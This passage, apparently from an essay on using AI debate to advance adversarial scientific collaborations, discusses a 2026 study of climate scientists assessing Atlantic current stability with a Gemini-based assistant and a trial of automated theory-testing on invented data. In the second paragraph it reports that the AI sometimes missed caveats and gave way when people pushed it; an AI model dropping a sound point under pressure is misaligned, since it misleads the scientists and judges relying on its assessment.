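A sceptic could say that this statement is a review article with some percentages added. AI can already help scientists write a good review. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026), 13 climate scientists used a system based on Google's Gemini to assess whether a major system of Atlantic currents is stable. This answer can't be checked against a known one either, because nobody can rerun the climate. The scientists covered 79 papers in 104 revisions and about 46 hours of combined work. They estimated that such a task normally takes 100 to 200 hours.

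The scientists kept most of what the AI wrote but contributed 58% of the final text. They found that the AI sometimes missed caveats and gave way when people pushed it. The study had no comparison group, and the scientists were among the paper's authors, so the time saved is only an estimate. If an AI debater likewise abandons a point under pressure, the judge should check the argument before listing the point as agreed.

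Trials closer to adversarial collaboration have used invented data. When the data were noisy, the automated system built by Chandramouli and colleagues failed to identify one of its three theories as the true one, and even ranked a false theory above it. The researchers suspect that the program that wrote the models was better at producing models for the other two theories. Two AI debaters could share such a bias, and the swap test would not detect it.

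Nobody seems to have run an AI debate on an adversarial collaboration that was still under way and then scored the debate against the result. Until someone does, a review article is the safer choice for a reader who only wants to know the state of a field. A debate has to offer more than a review does. McQueen and Müller require a new argument or a revised theory, which is a good standard. An objection that the advocate can easily answer from published work doesn't meet it.

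Their own first project met that standard. McQueen defended a proposal, based on IIT, that consciousness causes quantum systems to settle into definite states. With a neutral mediator, he and Müller worked through the simplest case they could construct. They found that the rate of this process could reflect differences between experiences only if the equations contained surprisingly many extra terms. Nobody had worked this out before, so no review could have reported it.

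An organiser can apply the same standard by marking every item in the statement that is missing from existing reviews. A second test is to compare the judges in step 8. If those who read the neutral review forecast the mouse result as well as those who read the debate, and suggest equally good experiments, the debate wasn't worth running.
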